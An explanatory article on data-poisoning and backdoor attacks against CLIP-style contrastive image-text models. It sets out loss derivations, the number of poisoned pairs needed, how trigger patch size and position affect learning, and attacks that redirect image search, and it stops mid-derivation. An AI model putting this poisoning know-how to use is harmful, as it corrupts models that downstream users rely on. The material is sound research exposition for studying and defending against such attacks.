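# Poisoning the image-text pairs that align contrastive multimodal models

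## How image-text pairs teach a model which words go with which images

Contrastive image-text models are neural networks that learn from captioned pictures which descriptions fit which images. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021 after training it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Developers use these models to search photo collections, to label images and as parts of larger systems such as image generators. Nobody reads the training data beforehand because there is too much of it. This leaves the models open to data poisoning, in which someone tries to change what a model learns by planting pictures with false captions where a data collector will pick them up.

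The attack works through the same calculations that teach a model to match pictures of dogs with the word "dog", so it doesn't require a bug in the training program.

### Two encoders and one loss

An image-text pair is a training example made of an image and its caption. CLIP uses an image encoder to turn the image into a list of numbers and a separate text encoder to turn the caption into another list. Each list is called an embedding. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which both encoders end in a linear projection, a matrix multiplication that makes the two lists the same length. This puts images and text in one shared space, where they can be compared by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated)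 to −1 (opposite).

Before training, these similarities mean nothing. The training program takes a batch of N pairs, computes the similarity of every image to every caption, and adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairings score high and the other N² − N combinations score low. The number it tries to bring down is the loss, which Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write out in full:

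$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x, z_j^t)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x, z_k^t)/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_k^x, z_k^t)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x, z_k^t)/\tau)}
$$

Here $z_j^x$ is the embedding of the j-th image in the batch, $z_k^t$ is the embedding of the k-th caption, sim is their cosine similarity, and τ (tau) is a positive number called the temperature. Each fraction converts similarities into a probability. The first half of the formula uses the probability of each image's own caption among all the captions in the batch, and the second half uses the probability of each caption's own image among all the images. The loss is called symmetric because it includes both directions.

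In a batch of three image-text pairs, a photograph of a dog might have a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 and 0.0 to the other two. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.07 gives 4.29, 1.43 and 0. Their exponentials are about 72.7, 4.2 and 1, which add up to about 77.8. The photograph's own caption therefore gets a probability of 72.7/77.8, or about 0.93, so the model has this pair nearly right. The loss for this image is −log 0.93, or about 0.07, which matches the temperature only by coincidence.

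Dividing the similarities by a small temperature stretches the differences between them, so the true caption can get a high probability. Without the temperature (τ = 1), the same three similarities would give the true caption a probability of only 0.39, hardly better than a guess among three. In a batch of 1,024 pairs, the true caption would get less than 1 percent even if the image matched it perfectly and opposed every other caption, because cosine similarity cannot go above 1 or below −1. Radford and colleagues start the temperature at 0.07 and let the model learn it along with its other parameters, but they cap its effect so that similarities are never multiplied by more than 100.

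The formula also determines how much each pair changes the encoders. For a single image, the slope of the loss with respect to the similarity of its own caption is (p − 1)/τ, where p is the probability that caption receives. For any other caption, the slope is p/τ. In the dog example, the slopes are −0.95 for the image's own caption and 0.77 and 0.18 for the others. If its own caption had received almost no probability, that slope would have been about −14. Training therefore changes the model much more on pairs it matches poorly than on pairs it already matches well. No term in the formula depends on whether a caption accurately describes its image.

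### What people do with the trained encoders

A model trained this way can do zero-shot classification, which means labeling images without any training on the labels. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". The text encoder embeds the descriptions, the image encoder embeds the image, and the model picks the class whose description has the embedding most similar to the image's. CLIP's developers wrote 80 templates for these descriptions so that each class is represented by more than one phrasing. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

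Retrieval uses the same comparison. A user types a sentence, the text encoder embeds it, and the system returns the stored images whose embeddings lie closest. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) treat this as an image search engine and point out that it depends on the text encoder as much as on the image encoder. The system can also start with an image and search for captions that fit it.

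Other developers discard the text encoder and use the image encoder as a feature extractor. They pass their own labelled images through it and train a linear classifier on the embeddings. This takes little compute, and the classifier is often accurate. These developers may never have seen any captions from the original training data. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, the first work on poisoning these models, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained such a classifier on 50,000 ImageNet images to test whether the poisoning would carry over.

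### Where the pairs come from

Developers train on unchecked captions partly because they are cheaper than labels. Carlini and Terzis cite an estimate of several million dollars for labelling ImageNet, and reviewing every caption by hand would cancel the saving. Captions also cover whatever people put online, while ImageNet covers only a thousand classes. Models trained on noisy web data also perform better on test images unlike the ones they have seen.

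Much of the research on poisoning uses one dataset, Conceptual Captions, known as CC3M for its roughly 3 million pairs. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, built it without human annotators from alt-text, the descriptions that website authors attach to images for people who cannot see them. According to Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, software discarded images with the wrong size or shape or with adult content, then captions that consisted of hashtags or search-engine bait. Next it dropped any pair in which no word of the caption matched a label that an image classifier gave the picture. Then it replaced names with general words, so that a named film star on a red carpet became "actor on the red carpet". In the post that announced the dataset, Sharma and Soricut (2018) reported that the process rejected 99.94 percent of more than 5 billion candidate images.

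A good deal of noise still got through this severe filter. Human raters found that about 90 percent of CC3M's captions fitted their images well. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the filters to make CC12M, a dataset of 12 million pairs, and the share fell to 76.6 percent, though that figure is rough because it rests on two raters and 100 examples. If the CC3M figure holds across the whole dataset, more than 300,000 of its captions fit poorly. A few hundred false captions would equal about a thousandth of that number.

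CC3M also degrades over time, because Google distributes it as a list of captions and web addresses, and anyone training on it has to download the images. Huang and colleagues could obtain only 2.3 million pairs. Some addresses were dead, and others returned a placeholder for the missing image, still paired with the original caption.

The other common test bed comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In *YFCC100M*, Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015) collected 99.2 million photographs that users had uploaded between 2004 and 2014, along with the users' titles, descriptions and tags. They filtered out almost nothing except items marked as screenshots or "other". Users did not write this text to train models, so it may not describe what the photograph shows. For example, Thomee and colleagues reproduce one photograph titled "Celebrating our 6th wedding anniversary in Villa Mary". *Large-Scale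 Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) reports that 20 percent of the images have only an automatic title and 4 percent have none. Radford and colleagues discarded photographs whose only text was file names or camera settings, and kept 15 million. In the poisoning literature, "YFCC" usually means this subset.

Both datasets are small compared with the 400 million pairs used to train OpenAI's model, and researchers use them because training takes so much computing time. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 hours of graphics-processor time to train one model on CC3M and 600 on YFCC, and an experiment may require dozens of models. The resulting models are weak. Huang and colleagues' CC3M models, which use a standard ResNet-50 network as the image encoder, label about 17 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) still run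 their main comparison on CC3M in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, so most of what researchers know about poisoning comes from models much smaller than those in commercial use.

### What counts as poisoning

A poisoned pair is an image-text pair that someone has added to the training data, or altered there, to teach the model a false association. Ordinary caption noise is not deliberate, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) excludes failures without an adversary from its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Careless errors vary, so they tend to cancel out over millions of examples, while poisoned captions usually all reinforce the same false association.

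However, accidental flaws in the data can also push a model in one direction. Huang and colleagues found that CC3M contains 798 entries with similar pictures of a birthday cake and an identical caption, and as far as they can tell, nobody meant any harm by them. They searched their trained model for an image pattern that would make it treat any picture as the cake. Pasting the pattern they found onto ImageNet pictures worked 92 percent of the time. The same procedure worked 99 percent of the time on a model that the open-source project OpenCLIP had trained on CC12M. Such a search can find a fooling pattern even in a clean model, so we can't tell from the success rates alone where the weakness came from, but Huang and colleagues identify the recovered patterns with the cake pictures.

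Altering an input at test time is a separate kind of attack, which NIST calls evasion. The model was trained on unpoisoned data, and the attacker makes small changes to an image until the model misidentifies it. People confuse the two attacks because one form of poisoning, the backdoor, also involves a doctored image at test time. The poisoned pairs train the model to treat any image with a certain pattern, the trigger, as the attacker's target, and the attacker later shows it an image with that trigger. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

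An attacker might also edit the model's weights, the learned numbers inside the encoders, instead of poisoning the data. In *Beyond Native Success* (2026), the attacker supplies a downloadable model and edits its weights before release so that a trigger in a text query corrupts the text encoder's output. *BadCLIP++* (2026) uses poisoned pairs but also gives the attacker complete control of training. Both are risks for anyone who downloads a model from a stranger. Success rates from such experiments do not apply to an attacker who can only put captioned pictures on the web.

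### What the attacker can and cannot do

The usual threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker, goes back to Carlini and Terzis. The attacker can add a small number of pairs to the training data but controls nothing else, including how others later use the model. The attacker also has no access to the data or method they use to train a classifier on top of it. Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know the model's architecture or training settings. In Chen and colleagues' version, the attacker replaces existing pairs instead of adding new ones, which makes little difference when so few pairs are involved. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) extends the setting to fine-tuning, the shorter second round of training in which a developer adapts an existing model to new data.

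The poisoning rate is the share of all training pairs that are poisoned, so 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million make a rate of 0.01 percent. Carlini and Terzis calculated that an attacker would have to alter a million images in CLIP's training set to reach the rates that earlier attacks on ordinary image classifiers needed. They judged that unrealistic and considered only attackers who could alter between 100 and 10,000 images.

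Huang and colleagues assume that the defender controls the whole training process and can inspect every pair, but does not know how many pairs are poisoned, what the trigger looks like or which class the attacker is targeting.

### Measuring whether an attack worked

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked test cases in which the model outputs the attacker's target. What counts as a case depends on the attack's aim. When the aim is to make the model misread one chosen image, Carlini and Terzis train 32 models and count how many misread it, so an ASR of 40 percent means that about two in five attempts succeeded. For a backdoor, Huang and colleagues add the trigger to ImageNet test images and count how many the model assigns to the target class, so an ASR of 40 percent would mean that the trigger works on two in five images. Papers also report clean accuracy,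 the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a victim would soon notice a model that had become worse at everything.

Retrieval returns a ranked list instead of a single answer, so Yang and colleagues use two other measures for it. Hit@K is the share of queries for which a target appears among the first K results. MinRank is the position of the first target in the results, averaged over the queries. Suppose the attacker wants searches for sheep to return aeroplanes, and for one query the first aeroplane comes fourth. That query is a miss for Hit@1 and a hit for Hit@5, and it contributes a 4 to the MinRank average. A successful attack raises Hit@K and lowers MinRank.

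Both numbers need a baseline, because some targets turn up by chance more often than others. When Yang and colleagues used randomly chosen texts as queries, one particular aeroplane photograph appeared in the first ten results 3.2 percent of the time. At least one aeroplane photograph appeared 20 percent of the time, because the collection held many of them.

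## False pairs that change one image or install a trigger

Carlini and Terzis ran two kinds of attack in 2021. In targeted poisoning, the attacker pairs every false caption with the one image that the model is meant to misclassify. In a backdoor attack, the attacker pairs the false captions with many different images that all have the same trigger pasted on.

### The two attacks written out

Let X be the clean training set and P the poisoned pairs. The victim trains on both and gets an image encoder f and a text encoder g. Someone then builds a classifier h on the image embeddings, either zero-shot or by training on labelled pictures.

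For targeted poisoning, the attacker picks an image x′, a wrong class y′, and a set C of captions that would suit y′. The poisoned pairs are

$$
P = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}
$$

and the attack succeeds if h(f(x′)) = y′. For a backdoor, the attacker also picks a trigger b and a small set S of ordinary images. Writing x ⊕ b for the image x with the trigger added, the poisoned pairs are

$$
P = \{(x_i \oplus b,\; c) : x_i \in S,\; c \in C\}
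$$

and the attack succeeds on a test image x if h(f(x ⊕ b)) = y′. The test image doesn't have to resemble anything in S.

The attacker does not control h, so the poisoned pairs can only shift the embedding f(x′), or f(x ⊕ b), and the attacker has to hope that whatever classifier is used later will label the shifted embedding y′.

### What the loss does with a false caption

The dog photograph from the earlier example had a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 and 0.0 to the two others in its batch. Suppose an attacker captions it as a game of basketball, and its similarity to this false caption is 0.1. Another pair in the batch has a caption about a dog, with a similarity of 0.3, and the third caption stays at 0.0. The exponentials are the same as before in a different order, so the false caption gets a probability of 4.2/77.8, or about 0.05. The loss is −log 0.05, or about 2.9,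 roughly forty times the loss for the true caption.

A large loss matters only through the change it causes in the encoders. To find that change, write $\ell$ for the loss on this one image, $s_k$ for the photograph's similarity to the k-th caption, with its own caption as number 1, and $p_k$ for the probability that caption receives. As before, the slope of $\ell$ is $(p_1-1)/\tau$ with respect to $s_1$ and $p_k/\tau$ with respect to every other similarity. When both embeddings have length one, each similarity is the dot product of the image embedding $z^x$ with a caption embedding $z_k^t$. Moving the image embedding therefore changes $s_k$ at the rate $z_k^t$. Multiplying each slope by its rate and adding up gives the gradient on the image embedding:

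$$
\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z^x} = -\frac{1-p_1}{\tau}\left(z_1^t - \sum_{k\neq 1}\frac{p_k}{1-p_1}\,z_k^t\right)
$$

*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the same formula for contrastive losses in general. Training moves the embedding in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the image goes towards its own caption and away from a weighted average of the others. (Only the part of the step that turns the embedding has any effect, because its length is fixed.)

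The factor in front, $(1-p_1)/\tau$, sets the strength of the pull. It rises from 0.95 with the true caption to 13.5 with the false one, about fourteen times as much. Inside the bracket, the caption about a dog gets a weight of 0.99 and the third caption gets 0.01, so a single step moves the photograph towards "basketball" and away from the only caption in the batch that describes it. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) shows that the slope on the matching pair always equals the sum of the slopes on the non-matching pairs, and that a small temperature concentrates the push on the nearest caption, which for a mislabelled image will often be the correct one.

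The same property also causes problems when there is no attacker. Chuang, Hjelm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views* that pairs mismatched by accident tend to have larger losses, so they get more weight than they should. Their alternative loss has a setting that shifts the weight towards pairs that already match. However, the model then learns less from difficult but correct pairs, and emphasis on those pairs makes ordinary training converge quickly on clean data.

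### Why the attacker cannot simply relabel the image

In ordinary supervised learning, each label is a fixed output class. If someone labels an image of a dog "basketball" and the model learns the example, all it can learn is to put that image in the basketball class.

A caption has no fixed position, because it passes through its own encoder, which training also adjusts. Carlini and Terzis describe three ways the model can bring together a false pair, such as a photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball. It can leave the text encoder unchanged and move the image to where captions about basketball lie, which is the result the attacker wants. It can leave the image encoder unchanged and move the caption to where pictures of dogs lie, in which case any later classifier can still recognize the photograph as a dog. Or it can move both part of the way. All three lower the loss, and nothing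 in the loss formula favors one over the others. This is a problem only for an attacker who wants to corrupt the image encoder in particular. Carlini and Terzis confirmed that the text encoder can be poisoned too.

The attack uses many different captions for the same class. Suppose fifty poisoned pairs join one dog photograph to fifty different sentences about basketball. Training could fit these pairs by moving the embeddings of all fifty sentences, but it is simpler to move the embedding of the one photograph.

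In each pass through the data, fifty gradients pull the photograph towards the sentences, and they largely agree in direction because the sentences have similar meanings. Each sentence is pulled towards the photograph only once. The sentences also share words with the captions of real basketball pictures elsewhere in the dataset, and training on those true pairs keeps pulling the words back towards their usual meanings. The photograph gets no such correction if it appears nowhere else in the data.

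The exact wording of the captions seems to matter little. Carlini and Terzis tried captions they found by searching the dataset for the name of the target class, some of which mention the word without describing the object. They also tried CLIP's 80 templates, which the zero-shot classifier later uses. The templates made the results less variable but did not raise the success rate by a statistically significant amount.

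### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch with a ResNet-50 image encoder, in batches of 1,024 pairs, for up to 30 passes through the data. They drew each target image at random from CC3M's validation set, which the models do not train on, and each target class at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each success rate comes from 32 trained models.

Poisoning three of CC3M's 3 million pairs succeeded 40 percent of the time, whereas a random image would land in a random class by chance about once in a thousand tries. Over 30 passes, the three pairs appear at most 90 times in roughly 88,000 training steps. Carlini and Terzis attribute the effect to overfitting, since neural networks memorise individual training examples and contrastive models show a larger gap between training and test performance than supervised ones.

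On YFCC, 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million succeeded 20 percent of the time, half the 40 percent success rate on the other dataset at the same poisoning rate of one in a million. With 32 models, these rates correspond to about 13 and 6 successes, and their standard errors are 7 to 9 percentage points. Luck could explain some or all of the difference between the datasets, but not why either success rate is above chance.

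These numbers also depend on how success is defined. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and Terzis counted an attack as successful if the target class was among the model's top five predictions. By that looser standard, attacks with two poisoned pairs succeeded 60 percent of the time. They had also tried averaging the target class's rank among all 1,000 classes, but this was nearly useless. Most attacks ranked the target class first, so one or two failures that ranked it far down the list could change the average substantially.

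Backdoors need more pairs, since the model has to learn to respond to the trigger on images it has never seen. With 300 poisoned pairs in CC3M, or 0.01 percent of the dataset, a backdoor triggered by a checkerboard patch covering less than 1 percent of the picture succeeded about 50 percent of the time. Neither attack lowered the models' accuracy on clean test images.

### Measuring a backdoor with fewer models

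Training 32 models for every variation on the backdoor would have been too expensive, so Carlini and Terzis introduced a steadier measure, the backdoor z-score, which lets them use eight models per estimate. It doesn't count labels at all. It compares how similar two random images look to the model when both carry the trigger with how similar two random images look when neither does:

$$
\text{z-score} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(u\oplus b),\,f(v\oplus b)\big)-\operatorname{mean}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(u),\,f(v)\big)}{\operatorname{sd}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(u),\,f(v)\big)}
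$$

Here u and v are random images, and sd is the standard deviation. Dividing by it makes models comparable, because one model may give all images higher similarities than another does.

In a model with 0.01 percent of its data poisoned, two ordinary images typically had a similarity of 0.1, while two images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78. Carlini and Terzis describe the higher figure as five standard deviations above normal, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14.

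The printed definition doesn't match that description because it divides by the variance rather than the standard deviation. The variance here would be about 0.018, which would give a z-score near 37 instead of 5. The formula above corrects this by dividing by the standard deviation, since a z-score is by definition a number of standard deviations.

The z-score serves as a proxy for attack success because the probability that two images share a class rises exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings, a relationship Carlini and Terzis checked on ImageNet. A high z-score shows that the model has learned to treat the trigger as important, but it doesn't directly show that the model classifies triggered images as the class the attacker chose.

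### What patch size and position do to learning

Carlini and Terzis used this measure to test how large the patch must be. They kept the number of poisoned pairs at 75 and varied the patch size on images 224 pixels wide. The models did not learn a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. They began to learn one of 4 by 4, and the effect grew until the patch reached 16 by 16, about half a percent of the image. Larger patches brought no significant gain, and the effect may even have begun to fall at 32 by 32. The patch evidently only has to be large enough for the image encoder to detect it reliably.

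The results on patch position were unexpected. A patch fixed in one corner was expected to be easier to learn than one that moved, and with few poisoned examples it was. With 75 poisoned pairs, a fixed patch gave a z-score of 2.5 when the test images had it in the same corner, and less when it appeared elsewhere. A patch in random positions gave a z-score of nearly zero.

With more than about 300 pairs, the randomly placed patch overtook the fixed one. Adding examples of the fixed patch helped only slightly, while the randomly placed patch became far more effective and worked wherever it appeared in the test image. Perhaps a fixed patch teaches the model to recognise the pattern only in one corner, which takes few examples to learn but doesn't transfer, while varied positions force it to recognise the pattern itself.

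### Why other experiments report nearly 100 percent

Huang and colleagues describe backdoors as almost perfect at the same 0.01 percent poisoning rate, and in their own test a patch trigger worked on 100 percent of images. Their targeted poisoning also had a 100 percent success rate with that share of poisoned pairs. Two other groups attacked undefended models as a baseline for testing defences. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, report a 95 percent success rate for a backdoor with only 75 poisoned pairs. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, report 78 percent with 150 pairs in a smaller dataset. All four groups used a ResNet-50 image encoder and data from CC3M.

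| Backdoor experiment | Training pairs | Training | False captions | Poisoned pairs | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | SGD with momentum, batch 1,024, up to 30 passes | found in the dataset | 300 (0.01%) | about 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | AdamW, batch 1,024, 30 passes | templates for "banana" | about 230 (0.01%) | 100% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 3 million | AdamW, batch 128, 64 passes | templates for "banana" | 75 (0.0025%) | 95.3% |
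| Bansal and colleagues | 3 million | as above | as above | 300 (0.01%) | 98.1% |
| Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman | 1 million | batch 512, 24 passes | for a random ImageNet class | 150 (0.015%) | 78% |

Huang and colleagues used the same batch size as Carlini and Terzis and nominally the same number of passes, so those settings can't explain the difference between 50 and 100 percent. The number of exposures to poisoned pairs can't explain it either. In the run with 75 poisoned pairs, Bansal and colleagues' model had 4,800 exposures in total, while Carlini and Terzis's models could have had up to 9,000.

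Several differences between the experiments remain as possible causes. One is the choice between SGD and AdamW, two methods for turning gradients into changes in the model. AdamW rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, so a rare but strong signal may change the model more. Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate (the basic step size) five times as high. Carlini and Terzis stopped training early if performance on held-out data no longer improved. The false captions also differed. Templates that repeat one class name tie the trigger to the words the zero-shot classifier will use, although this gave no clear advantage in the targeted attacks. Two of the groups tested only bananas, which may be an easy target. None of these experiments changed one factor while holding the rest fixed, so the cause is unknown.

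The effect of patch position also differs between setups. Bansal and colleagues placed their patch randomly and reached 95 percent with 75 pairs, while Carlini and Terzis's models learned almost nothing from a randomly placed patch with the same number of pairs. The crossover near 300 pairs is therefore specific to one training setup.

Research groups measure the success of targeted poisoning differently. To save computing time, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman trained one model instead of 32 and attacked 16 images in it at once, with 50 false captions for each. The model misclassified 15 of the 16 as intended, or 93.75 percent. Yang and colleagues expected a higher figure than Carlini and Terzis's, partly because their own dataset was a third of the size. Because their figure covers many images in one model, it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

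### What a poisoned model has learned

Bansal and colleagues explain the backdoor as a spurious co-occurrence of the trigger and the target class. The poisoned pairs contain varied images that share only the trigger, with captions that share only the target class. A model can therefore lower its loss on all of these pairs at once by linking the trigger to the class and ignoring the rest of each image.

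To see whether this happens, they took 500 ImageNet photographs, made a copy of each with a faint noise pattern blended into the whole picture as the trigger, and compared the embeddings of copy and original. They measured distance as 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so it is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 2 for unrelated ones. In a clean model, the average distance between a photograph and its triggered copy was 0.4, a cosine similarity of 0.8. In the poisoned model, the distance was 1.62, a similarity of 0.19, and the triggered copies formed their own cluster regardless of what they showed. Huang and colleagues also describe triggered images as clustering together, which they attribute to the trigger being such a strong signal.

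Bansal and colleagues found that photographs of real bananas lay among the other clean images, at a distance of 1.5 from the triggered ones. The poisoned model still labelled about 99 percent of triggered images as bananas, because it had tied the trigger to the word "banana" rather than to the look of the fruit. Zero-shot classification compares images with text descriptions, not with other images, so a triggered picture only has to lie closer to "a photo of a banana" than to the other 999 descriptions.

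The kind of trigger may also affect what the model learns. In *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split image embeddings into the contributions of different parts of the encoder. Triggers confined to a patch mainly affected the attention heads, which combine information from different places in an image. Triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected the multi-layer perceptrons, which process each place separately. Two backdoors with the same success rate can therefore affect different parts of the network.

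The co-occurrence account describes the result of training, and Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman offer an account of the process, based on how gradients add up. Thousands of true pairs match pictures of cats with captions about cats. Because these pairs resemble one another, they change the encoders in similar directions, and together they quickly make the encoders represent cat pictures and cat captions similarly. A poisoned pair resembles no such group, so its gradient doesn't line up with those of the clean pairs, and the similarity between its image and its caption grows more slowly early in training.

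As an illustration, they paired a picture of a deer with 15 captions about trucks, and at intervals during training they found the caption closest to each image in a large random pool. Most clean images were closest to a caption from their own category, and the deer was not closest to captions about trucks. The model was being trained with their own defence, which regularly replaces an image's caption with another, so this result doesn't show how an undefended model would behave.

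Slow early learning is consistent with the strong pull in the dog example, because that example assumed a model that already recognised dogs. At the start of training, the encoders can't yet match images to captions. In a batch of 1,024, each pair's own caption gets a probability of about one in a thousand, whether it is true or false, so every pair gets nearly the same pull, about 14 at a temperature of 0.07. The true pairs also reinforce one another, while the false pair has no such support. As training goes on, the true pairs come to match and their pulls shrink towards zero, but the false pair keeps nearly its full pull until the model has learned it. On this reasoning, poisoning should take hold late in training. Consistent with this, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman stopped after 24 passes because further training hardly improved the model but made it easier to poison.

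## False pairs that redirect a whole class of words to a class of images

Class-level poisoning pairs texts about one class with images of another. An attacker might pair many sentences about sheep with photographs of aeroplanes, so that people who later search for sheep find aeroplanes among the results. Yang and colleagues, who tested this attack on image search, give a more harmful example in which a user types a description of a child playing with a dog and gets hateful images.

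This attack has no trigger. In a backdoor attack, the trigger can be a planted pattern or, as *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes, a chosen concept that happens to appear in the image. This attack affects ordinary queries instead, so the attacker needs no access to the model after training. It is also easier to notice than a backdoor, since anyone who searches for sheep can see that something is wrong.

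The false association also has to work on sentences and pictures that were not in the training data. In targeted poisoning, the model can memorise the one photograph it has to misread. In a backdoor attack, the test images are new but the trigger stays the same. In class-level poisoning, no image or trigger repeats exactly. Yang and colleagues did not fix a trigger word, and one of their test queries, "Two lambs, one white and one black, graze on grass", doesn't contain the word "sheep".

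### Three attacks on an image search engine

Let $C_A$ be a set of training captions about class A, and $X_B$ a set of training images of class B. In the simplest of the three attacks, every false pair joins a caption from $C_A$ to the same image x′ from another class. These pairs have the same form as in targeted poisoning, but Carlini and Terzis tested how the model labels x′, while Yang and colleagues test whether searching with new sentences about A returns x′.

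The second attack is class-level poisoning proper. The false pairs combine captions about A with various images of B:

$$
P \subset \{(x, c) : x \in X_B,\; c \in C_A\}
$$

The attack succeeds if new sentences about A return new images of B. The third attack uses one batch of false pairs for several such goals, $(A_1,B_1)$ to $(A_m,B_m)$. The experiments used $m = 2$.

All of these experiments start from OpenAI's trained CLIP with the Vision Transformer ViT-B/32 as its image encoder. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it for 10 passes on one of two poisoned datasets. The first, Flickr-PASCAL, combines about 32,000 captioned Flickr photographs without class labels with half of PASCAL, a set of 1,000 photographs in 20 equal classes. The other half of PASCAL is the test collection. The second, COCO, has about 123,000 photographs of everyday objects. Its test collection has 3,900 images, 50 from each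 of 78 classes. The photographs in both datasets each have about five captions.

For the first two attacks, Yang and colleagues used 125 false pairs in Flickr-PASCAL (a poisoning rate of 0.08 percent) and 1,420 in COCO (0.24 percent). The two-goal attack used about twice those rates. Each table cell shows the baseline, then the result after poisoning.

| Attack | Dataset | Queries → target | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
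|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Flickr-PASCAL | sheep → an aeroplane picture | 0% → 32% | 3% → 93% | 3% → 97% | 79 → 2.2 |
| One image | COCO | boat → a dog picture | 0% → 2% | 2% → 47% | 4% → 78% | 154 → 12.7 |
| One class | Flickr-PASCAL | sheep → aeroplane | 2% → 28% | 9% → 86% | 20% → 94% | 51 → 2.2 |
| One class | COCO | boat → dog | 2% → 1% | 7% → 21% | 12% → 52% | 123 → 15.3 |
| Two classes | Flickr-PASCAL | sheep → aeroplane | 5% → 35% | 12% → 86% | 22% → 98% | 47 → 2.2 |
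| Two classes | Flickr-PASCAL | sofa → bird | 5% → 1% | 15% → 25% | 21% → 55% | 34 → 12.8 |
| Two classes | COCO | boat → dog | 2% → 2% | 6% → 27% | 12% → 60% | 125 → 13.9 |
| Two classes | COCO | zebra → train | 1% → 1% | 2% → 18% | 3% → 52% | 288 → 12.8 |

After the class-level attack on Flickr-PASCAL, 86 percent of sheep queries returned an aeroplane in the top five results, and the highest-ranked aeroplane was in second place on average. The test half of PASCAL has 25 sheep photographs, so an aeroplane in second place ranks above at least 24 of them. Adding the second goal did not weaken the first.

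The baseline understates the change because about one in twenty of its randomly chosen sentences are about aeroplanes. A fairer comparison is the same sheep queries on CLIP before any fine-tuning, where only one query in 125 had an aeroplane in the first five results. Comparing with the original CLIP also explains why Hit@1 seems to fall after poisoning on COCO. Boat queries put a dog first once in 250 tries on the original CLIP and three times after poisoning.

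Much of COCO's apparent resistance compared with Flickr-PASCAL comes from its larger test collection. Rank 15 among COCO's 3,900 pictures and rank 2 among Flickr-PASCAL's 500 are both in the top half percent. The COCO labels are also rougher. Yang and colleagues labeled each photograph with one randomly chosen object in it, so a "boat" caption may not mention a boat. Even so, someone who looks only at the first result on COCO would almost never see a dog.

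### What the overall scores can hide

Yang and colleagues measured ordinary retrieval by how often the right image for a caption ranked in the top ten. On Flickr-PASCAL, the rate was 97.1 percent for a cleanly fine-tuned model and 96.8 percent after the class-level attack. On COCO, it rose from 83.6 to 86.6 percent. The largest drop was on Flickr-PASCAL, where an attack with two goals lowered the rate to 95.4 percent.

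These averages are a poor way to detect the attack, because sheep captions make up only a twentieth of the Flickr-PASCAL test. If every sheep caption failed, the score would drop by five points. In COCO, which has 78 classes, the failure of one class would lower it by little more than one point. Yang and colleagues also computed the scores within batches of images instead of the whole collection, which makes the right image easier to find. Clean accuracy measures inputs that a backdoor leaves alone, but this attack affects ordinary queries, so a developer would have to check the results for each class.

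### Why the aeroplane tends to come second

A single poisoned photograph may have no true pairs to counteract the false ones, but in class-level poisoning both the captions and the pictures do. When false pairs match sheep captions with aeroplane pictures, the true pairs still pull sheep captions toward sheep pictures and aeroplane pictures toward aeroplane captions.

The loss function gives a rough idea of where this ends up. For a given caption, the model has to guess which image in the batch belongs to it, and the loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true odds. Suppose the data holds n true pairs about sheep, m true pairs about aeroplanes, and k false pairs that join sheep captions to aeroplane pictures. Out of n + k sheep captions, n go with a sheep and k with an aeroplane. But the batch also contains images that belong to other captions, and aeroplane pictures turn up there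 in proportion to m + k, sheep pictures in proportion to n. If a batch has one of each, the odds that the sheep picture is the right one are therefore

$$
\frac{n/n}{k/(m+k)} = 1 + \frac{m}{k}
$$

to 1. The logarithm of the model's odds is the difference in similarity divided by the temperature τ, so the ideal difference is

$$
\mathrm{sim}(\text{sheep picture}) - \mathrm{sim}(\text{aeroplane picture}) = \tau \log\left(1+\frac{m}{k}\right)
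$$

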